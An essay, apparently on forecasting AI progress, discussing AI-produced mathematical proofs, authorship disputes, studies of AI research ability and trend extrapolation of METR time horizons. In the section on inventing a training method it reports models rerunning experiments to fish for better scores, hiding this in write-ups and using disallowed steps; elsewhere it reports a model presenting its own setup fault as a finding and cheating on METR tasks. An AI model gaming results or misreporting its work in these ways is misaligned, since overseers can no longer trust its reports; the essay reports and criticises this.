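The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid motion allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem allows such a force, so the theorem answers the prize question, but it does not cover a fluid that moves without an outside force. OpenAI also proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction, can break down without an outside force.

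OpenAI's announcement of 8 September came with a written proof and a Lean version, so the main dispute was over who deserved the credit, not whether the result was correct. Part of the credit belongs to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose earlier work on outside forces, known as forcing, supplied the strategy. OpenAI's staff also contributed during the 88 hours of work. The 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that researchers had carried key ideas from one team of agents to another, a role Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared to that of a bumble bee. This was a smaller contribution than coming up with the ideas, but choosing which ones to carry took judgement.

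The dispute itself involved Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who had worked together privately for about a year with the help of Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives most of the dates:

- **15 August:** Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained their key results on the Euler equations and a related system, using an outside force.
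- **22 August:** Lean accepted the first of their AI-generated proofs.
- **28 August:** OpenAI began training its new model.
- **1 September:** OpenAI set its agents to work after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems.
- **3 September:** Buckmaster contacted an OpenAI mathematician after hearing that news of the pair's progress had reached the company.
- **5 September:** OpenAI's agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof.
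- **7 September:** Buckmaster published a statement about the pair's work and OpenAI's conduct.

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced OpenAI's. Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, but that Bubeck said its Euler proof took a completely different route. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both groups could have built on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

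A second question was whether the pair's unpublished ideas had entered the model through its training data. Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex throughout the project and wondered whether they could have influenced the model, but he did not accuse OpenAI of using them. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quoted the company as saying this was unlikely, though it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair had helped improve its models. OpenAI also said an investigation had found that the pair's Codex prompts from the previous two months had not influenced the model, but the pair had been working for about a year. Outsiders can't confirm OpenAI's account because it has not published the investigation or the full logs.

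Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck had twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck denied trying to take away credit for Alpöge's own work, and apologised for asking why Buckmaster would ruin a career by going public. The dispute matters for research ethics but provides little evidence about what the model can do.

OpenAI's paper names only "OPENAI" as its author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", objected that this hides where the strategy came from and what the staff and the agents each contributed. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reported that Anthropic lists Claude as an author, while the Leiden Declaration, signed by thousands of mathematicians, reserves authorship for people.

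### Who did the work on other proofs

The Riemann proof involved a different kind of collaboration. Alpöge was already an accomplished number theorist. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By his account, he set the direction and Claude completed the proof. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but his account gives the human more credit than would probably suit the company's marketing. It supports the claim that an expert with Claude can prove the Riemann hypothesis, but does not establish that Claude could have done so alone.

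Some researchers state more plainly what the model did and what they did themselves. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for a classic problem, finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three then verified and simplified the argument. They had an incentive to claim more of the credit, so their statement is more believable than a similar one from OpenAI would be.

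Forecasters can also test a model's contribution by checking whether a different team can repeat the success. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, but the two proofs give different bounds, so neither is simply a copy of the other. When two companies' systems solve the same problem, the success is less likely to have come from one gifted employee's secret hint.

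### Whether a result matters

OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, and their importance was especially hard to judge because so many arrived at once. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the results, but not all, came with Lean proofs.

The most celebrated result is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems that computers can't solve exactly in a reasonable time, so people settle for approximate answers. One such problem is to split the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions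 a computer can check quickly. The proof has a Lean certificate.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes some first reactions from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for many years. The proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", a way of representing information that differs from the ones specialists had used. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help, and its citations were often irrelevant. But Moshkovitz also thought that mathematicians had a lot to learn from it.

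These reactions, from someone well placed to know, support the view that the proof contains a new idea. They also suggest that the proof's value to other researchers will depend on whether people can extract that idea. A day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 proofs so far. OpenAI promised better citations and explanations in future releases, and said it would fund workshops on the major results.

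A result can be important in theory but useless in practice. One of the 372 results improves on the running time for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout engineering, which had been proportional to n log n since the 1960s. The new running time replaces log n with log n raised to a power so slightly below 1 that no computer would run noticeably faster. Another result shows that a certain kind of helper program exists for any quantum computation, but gives no efficient way to build it. Aaronson still thought that any one of a dozen such results could have been the result of the year in its area.

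Many leading mathematicians think counting solved problems is the wrong measure. On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories, including Terence Tao and Maryna Viazovska, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal, and that the companies' race to solve famous problems harms mathematics. According to The Pioneer's summary, they object that the race rewards fast announcements over readable arguments, proper attribution and careful review.

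Solving a hard problem used to be a good proxy for understanding it, because a person had to understand the problem to solve it. Tao compared the effort to lifting weights at a gym, where having a machine lift them for you defeats the purpose. A proof of 17 million lines that nobody can yet explain provides a result without that understanding. The medallists conceded the models' ability and questioned the value of the results.

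In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agreed that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warned that rushing to translate all of mathematics into code could do lasting damage. They would prefer a slower, coordinated effort that helps people explore the subject.

### What each case should change in a forecast

The Erdős episode of 2025 should have raised a forecaster's estimate of how well models search the literature, but barely changed the estimate of how well they do original research. It is also a reason to wait for an outside specialist's confirmation before accepting that a little-known problem was open.

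After the Navier–Stokes proof, a forecaster should be almost certain that a large team of agents can settle a famous problem when mathematicians direct it and it has a published strategy to build on. The proof is weaker evidence of what models can do alone. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that models can find the decisive idea for such a problem without help. A proof like this one might be only twice as likely to appear if they can as if they can't, since people could supply the missing idea. The odds then rise from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%. Now suppose OpenAI published complete logs with no human idea in them, and that such logs would be 20 times as likely if models could work alone. The odds would instead rise from 1:4 to 20:4, a probability of 83%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much evidence a company withholds when it keeps its logs private.

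The October release is better evidence of how often and how widely models succeed. A forecaster can treat a main theorem as proved when its Lean code states that theorem and passes the checks. For the other papers, three retractions out of several hundred suggest that a small allowance for errors is enough. Forecasters should not treat the number 372 as a count of equally important discoveries.

The Riemann proof makes it hard to argue that Navier–Stokes was a lucky exception or that only OpenAI could produce such results. It was also certified quickly, so forecasters no longer have to wait years for referees to decide whether a long proof is right. They should not expect people to understand such proofs any sooner, though, and any forecast of research without human guidance should count this proof as a collaboration between people and a model.

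## Whether success in mathematics shows research ability in other fields

The fifth premise is that the ability models show in mathematics extends to other fields. People who accept it usually reason that proving a long-open conjecture takes planning, persistence and knowledge of a large literature. They add that research in other fields takes the same abilities, so models should soon do original work in biology or economics too.

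The main reason to doubt that success in mathematics shows research ability in other fields is that a computer can easily check a proof, but not most other research. A developer can therefore train a model by rewarding valid proofs, and can run many attempts and keep the one that works. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and a proof checker will find it. Now suppose the 500 attempts are papers in a field with no such checker, and five of them are good. An expert who read all 500, recognised every good paper and wrongly approved 5% of the bad ones would approve about 30, of which about 25 would be bad.

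Most research also needs judgement about which questions to ask, which experiments would answer them and how much the evidence shows. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, said the biggest question for policymakers and science funders was how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

Much of the evidence comes from AI research. Some of that work resembles mathematics because a program can check the result, for example by measuring whether a change makes training faster. Other parts, such as explaining why a method works, can't be scored automatically. Forecasters are especially interested in this field because models that could do AI research might speed up the progress forecasters are trying to predict.

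### Inventing a method and writing a paper

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the kind of chip used to train models, to beat a strong existing method. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet.

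On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from steps the task's rules did not allow. After correcting for both, the researchers put the figure at 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying earlier methods. According to the full report (Owen, 2026), Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is close to no improvement.

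Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. A researcher using such a model would have to check all of its work, which would reduce the time saved.

The training data of two newer models probably included descriptions of SDPO, but neither model matched its performance. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. The idea was therefore hard to implement even for models that had probably seen it before.

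The comparison is demanding, though, because SDPO is a single method that Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Many human researchers with the same 3,000 hours would also have failed to find anything as good, so the test does not show that the models did worse than a typical researcher.

A second study gave models less well-defined goals. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the second was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the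 results as if reviewing for a conference.

One paper scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, but they abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after testing them on small, artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not rethink the research.

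The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. They needed human help with only one software fault. Before the study, nine of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often such an agent would succeed. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that the agent would produce an acceptable paper, and an agent with that success rate would fail twice in a row 49% of the time (0.7²). The pattern of mistakes is more informative, and another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software reproduced nearly all of those mistakes.

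### Research with a measurable goal

Models have done much better when a researcher can state the goal as a number. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already identified the failures and decided how to measure them, which is often a large part of the research.

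*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a skill that seems closer to judgement, choosing which experiment to run next. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts designed experiments and drew conclusions from them on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent carried out all the experiments, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each task.

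That is a strong result because the comparison is with the best expert attempt, not the average one. Models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best model at the end of 2025 would have been only about a quarter as efficient as the best expert. However, the measure covers how efficiently a model uses computing power, not whether the question it works on is interesting.

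Models seem much worse at judging research before anyone has done it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs labelled by experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026), which reran the test in November, found two newer models near chance and one below it.

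The TasteVal and TASTE results are compatible. In TasteVal, a model sees the outcome of each experiment and can correct a poor choice with the next one. In TASTE, it has to predict which proposal experts would prefer, without feedback. Models could improve rapidly at the first task without improving at the second, and the November rerun suggests that this is happening.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examined tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. In October 2026, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

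The figures come from real work, which makes them more relevant than most benchmark scores, but they depend on which tasks the researchers chose to hand over. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, and it would understate improvement if they began handing over harder tasks. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours is low compared with METR's software tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours. Tasks inside a company often depend on unwritten knowledge and other people's code, which benchmarks usually leave out.

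### Other professional work

Epoch AI has also tested models on the ordinary work of its staff, including planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Staff graded the output by the standards they apply to one another's work, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

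*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, so GPT-6 Astra's lead in mathematics gave it no lead here. GPT-6 Astra did poorly on a small experiment testing other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, missing a fault in the set-up that a careful researcher would have noticed.

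A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues pointed out that models may have met the easier requirements, and that someone still has to find and fix every mistake. Every output would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it.

In the November round, Hong again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a gap that a forecaster could not have predicted from their roughly equal ECI scores alone. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

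Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered, which matters when interpreting the claim that no model met the standard on any task. It dropped a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing mastered tasks, the remaining ones will always be tasks that models fail.

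AI agents with high test scores similarly do worse than people on most freelance projects, but the gap is closing. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a person's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best result had risen from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Fable 5. The newer tests also used better supporting software, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

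### Physics and simulated experiments

Some of the strongest results outside AI research are in subjects close to mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Theoretical physicists work largely by calculation and proof, so success there is limited evidence of research ability in less mathematical fields.

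Experimental science also requires a researcher to notice when a theory or an instrument is misleading. In a newsletter, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test of this skill. An agent gets a simulated sample of an unknown material, a program that predicts how heat moves through it, and the data from one heating experiment. It can design four more experiments, and then must estimate three physical properties of the sample, give a 95% interval for each, and predict a measurement it is not allowed to make.

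The prediction program may have a hidden flaw, such as ignoring a glued joint in the sample or heat escaping through the sides. An agent that relies on the program without checking it will then give precise but wrong answers. When the program left out some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting.

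The test is evidence that the best models can design experiments to check their own assumptions, which a proof does not require. But the sample, heating and measurements are all simulated. In a physical laboratory, experiments can take weeks, instruments drift, and a technician may mislabel a sample. The range of possible flaws is also open-ended, whereas a simulation's designers have to choose the flaws in advance.

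### Whether AI makes researchers faster

A model that can't run a research project may still help the people who do. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not others. The developers expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down by 19%. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster, as Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalled.

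The models in the trial are nearly two years old, so it no longer measures what current AI can do. It is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) cited the unreliability of such estimates when it concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk. It also criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and their lack of detail.

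METR found it impractical to repeat the trial once developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Participants in a later survey reported roughly twofold gains. In its 2026 survey, METR asked separately about speed and value, because people may use AI to quickly finish many tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Kwa gave the example of colleagues who redid a project's entire statistical method for one check.

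A newer study design lets every participant use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. This measures the benefit of using a better model rather than of using AI at all, and it covers only one task, which had a clear numerical goal.

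Kwa tried to estimate the total benefit at Anthropic. The company had reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. More code is not the same as more research, so Kwa used a standard economic model:

U = M^β

Here U is the factor by which a researcher's output increases, M is the factor by which the amount of code increases, and β is the share of time the researcher used to spend coding. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is √8, or about 2.8. But AI may write more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for that reduces the estimate to about 2. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, but others at METR disagreed with the analysis.

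If each researcher produces 2.5 times as much, research as a whole speeds up by less, because experiments also need computing power. One formula that Kwa discussed raises the increase in researchers' output to the power 0.55, so a 2.5-fold increase in output speeds up research about 1.7 times. This helps explain why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress, even though its researchers were producing far more code.

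METR found that Anthropic was progressing on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) noted that the evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. The evidence is also about people working with models, and those people can choose the questions and discard bad results themselves.

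### How experts grade research

When no program can check a result, a study's outcome depends on its graders. Graders who know that an AI wrote a paper may be harsher or more lenient than usual, and the graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues knew this. They had also spent months answering the same questions themselves, so they might have preferred their own approach. They also knew the subject far better than an ordinary reviewer would.

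Blind review removes the first bias, but a developer can still submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9²⁰). An acceptance is more informative when the developer reports every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cited a system called AI Scientist-v2, which wrote three papers for a workshop in 2025, one of which scored above the threshold for acceptance.

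Human reviewers also often disagree. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021, and they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. To judge how bad that is, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which compares agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would agree on 62.5% of decisions (0.25² + 0.75²). They actually agreed on about 75%, so κ is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.33. A single acceptance or rejection of a borderline paper is therefore weak evidence. On the TASTE proposals, people had a κ of 0.54 and the best model had 0.20.

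Blinding the graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues would probably not have changed the verdicts, because both papers clearly fell short of acceptance. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review, and the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision.

Using models as graders would be cheaper, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Results also depend on the comparison group. In the same round, two Claude models matched a contractor's analysis of a data centre but fell short of an employee's standard. Accurate headlines about these two comparisons would give opposite impressions.

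### Why the studies disagree

The studies of AI research and professional work differ in how clearly they define success and in who decides whether a model has achieved it.

| Study | Task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues | Reduce ten known failures | Measured behaviour | Beat ideas from 28 researchers |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choose experiments | Efficient use of computing power | 2.3 times the best expert attempt |
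| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours | Completion without help | 46% |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a training method | Share of a human method's gain | 15% and 2% |
| Hong | Epoch AI's own work | Employee standard | Not met on any task |
| Baig, Joren and Benton | Choose the better proposal | Agreement with experts | 60%, against 77% for people |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Write a conference paper | Verdict of the original authors | Both rejected |

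Task length explains part of the pattern. The agents given six days made poor early choices and never recovered, which is less likely to happen in a two-hour task. But length can't be the whole explanation, because models were bad at choosing between two proposals, which is a short task, and they have succeeded on open mathematical problems after working for days.

A clear goal seems to matter more, since models did best where they could measure their progress. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had a numerical target when they tried to match SDPO and still failed, partly because random variation between training runs could look like progress. A proof checker avoids this problem because it gives the same result every time it checks a given proof.

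The studies also tested different models, so some of the disagreement may just reflect progress between them. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, is older than Opus 5.5, which beat the experts at choosing experiments. Giving one model both kinds of task would help separate the effect of the task from that of the model. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their study with newer models, including Fable 5.

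For now, a forecaster should expect success in mathematics to carry over first to work whose results can be tested quickly and reliably, such as making software run faster. A model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be much weaker evidence that it could run a good study in medicine or economics. It is uncertain how much this limited carryover slows progress in AI, because nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their research is open-ended and how much consists of improving a measurable score.

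## How a forecast of a capability gain is made

After working out what models can do today, a forecaster predicts what they will do next. The usual steps are to turn a vague claim into a question with a date, write rules for settling it, extend a past trend, allow for the trend being wrong, combine several people's forecasts, and revise the result as news arrives.

### From a claim to a question

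Company leaders often predict "powerful AI" by some year without saying what would prove them wrong. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to make one such prediction precise enough to test, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. The post gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but said it would have been better to include intermediate ones. Without them, outsiders can't check a forecast for 2027 until 2027, whereas a prediction of what models would be able to do by mid-2026 could have provided evidence for or against it much earlier.

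A precise question also sets limits on cost and reliability. For its question about overall progress by 2030, the LEAP panel counts an ability only if an AI system has it cheaply and reliably. Murphy and colleagues define "cheaply" to mean that the computing costs no more than a professional's pay for the same working time. The Navier–Stokes proof, which took 88 hours and millions of dollars of computing, would fail that test. It could still count for LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, which has no cost limit.

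### The same proof under two sets of rules

LEAP and Metaculus both ask about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems, but their resolution criteria differ in almost every detail.

| | LEAP | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must do | Solve a problem or substantially assist | Solve it, or show it to be undecidable, "operating independently" |
| Who must confirm it | The Clay Mathematics Institute | A peer-reviewed mathematics journal, by publishing the proof |
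| What forecasters give | Probabilities for the ends of 2027, 2030 and 2040 | A date |

AI gave at least substantial help with the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof settles LEAP's question in the ordinary sense of the words. The question remains formally open, pending credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people who say they had substantial help from AI, found a solution. If the solvers are people, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution probably could not have been produced without it.

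The Clay Mathematics Institute has come close to such a report. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled", but described the institute's process as "deliberately unhurried". The institute issued another statement on 4 December, after the Riemann proof. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute said that a formal check is not enough for the prize and mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

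The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allow an award only if a suitable refereed outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept it. Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI announced it, the institute could not award the prize before September 2028. LEAP's criteria don't make clear whether it will wait for this full process or accept a plain statement from the institute that someone has found a solution. If LEAP waits, its answer for the end of 2027 will be "no", more than a year after AI solved the problem. If it accepts a statement, the answer could be "yes" much sooner.

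The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The institute could still recognise the solution, because it does not accept submissions and decides for itself what to examine. But someone has to get the proof into a suitable publication.

The Metaculus question remains open after the proof, partly because it requires publication in a journal and OpenAI released the paper on its own website. People also disagree about how independent the AI was. OpenAI described the solution as "AI-generated", while Quanta Magazine credited "mathematicians at OpenAI". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) noted that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. Since OpenAI's staff carried ideas between teams of agents, a strict reader could say the proof will never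 qualify, even if a journal publishes it.

A third question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), is about who will solve the next problem, not when. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. Someone could agree with that figure and still expect no solution until the 2030s, so it is not the chance of an AI proof in the next few years.

### Choosing a trend to extend

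When a measured trend exists, forecasters usually start from it. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have reached on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and time horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Two doublings would turn five hours into 20, so the long-run trend implied somewhat less than that by December. Recent progress looked faster, but it was unclear whether the trend had changed, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40.

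The choice of window matters a great deal here. If a horizon starts the year at five hours and doubles every d days, then

horizon after a year = 5 × 2^(365/d)

Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR published doubling times for several windows. On the set of tasks it had been using until then, they give these results:

| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
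| 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 23 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 51 hours |

Cotra's median was close to the trend since 2023. The trend since 2024 pointed to a figure above Cotra's 80th percentile.

Fitting a trend over a long window includes more models, so a few unusual results matter less. If developers release models at a steady rate, halving the window halves both the number of data points and the time they span, which makes the estimated slope about 2.8 times as uncertain (2^1.5). But a long window also averages the current pace with an older one that may no longer apply. A short, recent window is better when something identifiable has changed, such as the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. Without such a reason, forecasters can easily pick whichever start date gives the most dramatic slope.

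Forecasters who can't decide between two trends can give each a weight. Cotra's median is about a quarter of the way from the 2019 trend to the 2024 trend, measured in doublings. That was a reasonable compromise in January but was outdated within weeks.

### From 24 hours to more than 100

In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On 5 March Cotra guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

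Part of that revision comes from the higher starting point. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 35 hours in the remaining ten months, already well above the January median. The rest comes from assuming faster growth, since reaching 100 hours in that time requires the horizon to double about every 100 days. That is slightly slower than the 89-day doubling time METR found for models since 2024 on its new set of tasks, so the revised forecast did not depend on the two-month doubling between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 continuing.

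Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its confidence interval was so wide and because agents had done projects that would take a person weeks or months. They had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run), and had adapted a large game to run on a different system. The tasks were unusually well specified and the results were imperfect, though still better than most people had expected.

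### How wide to make the range

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to express uncertainty about them in doublings. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours extends about 0.7 doublings on each side of 24 hours. If the distribution was normal on that scale, its standard deviation was about 0.84 doublings. A horizon of 100 hours is 2.1 doublings above 24, or about 2.5 standard deviations, so it would have less than a 1% chance under this distribution, yet Cotra considered it likely seven weeks later.

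Cotra's actual distribution probably gave more probability to extreme outcomes, since the January forecasts also included a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year. Still, a range that looks wide can give very little probability to an outcome that soon seems likely.

One way to avoid this is to add up the sources of error separately. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.93 doublings from measurement alone, which is more than the whole of Cotra's January range implies. Suppose the forecaster is also unsure of the pace, with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings over the year. If the two errors are independent, the total is

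√(0.93² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.16 doublings

With the median still at 24 hours, the 20th and 80th percentiles would then be about 12 and 47 hours, and a reported figure above 100 hours would have a nearly 4% chance. Even a 4% chance is low, which suggests that the main problem was the assumed pace rather than the measurement error.

### When the benchmark saturates

A trend can continue after the test can no longer measure it reliably. METR warned in May that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, so Cotra's median forecast from January was beyond what the test could measure well. METR could add longer tasks, as Cotra had expected, but a new set of tasks can also change the estimates for old models.

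Saturation also makes the forecast hard to settle. Depending on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either below Cotra's 20th percentile or above the 80th. A forecaster can reduce such disputes by writing a fallback rule in advance. For several questions that depend on published data, LEAP will consult at least three outside experts if the data are missing, while for the Millennium question the fallback answer is "no".

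Cotra also doubted that time horizons would remain meaningful at such lengths. A team can divide a month-long software project into parts more easily than an hour-long bug fix. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, as a long school test is a collection of half-minute questions, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size by dividing them up. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. A colleague at METR suggested measuring how long tasks would take a large team instead of one person.

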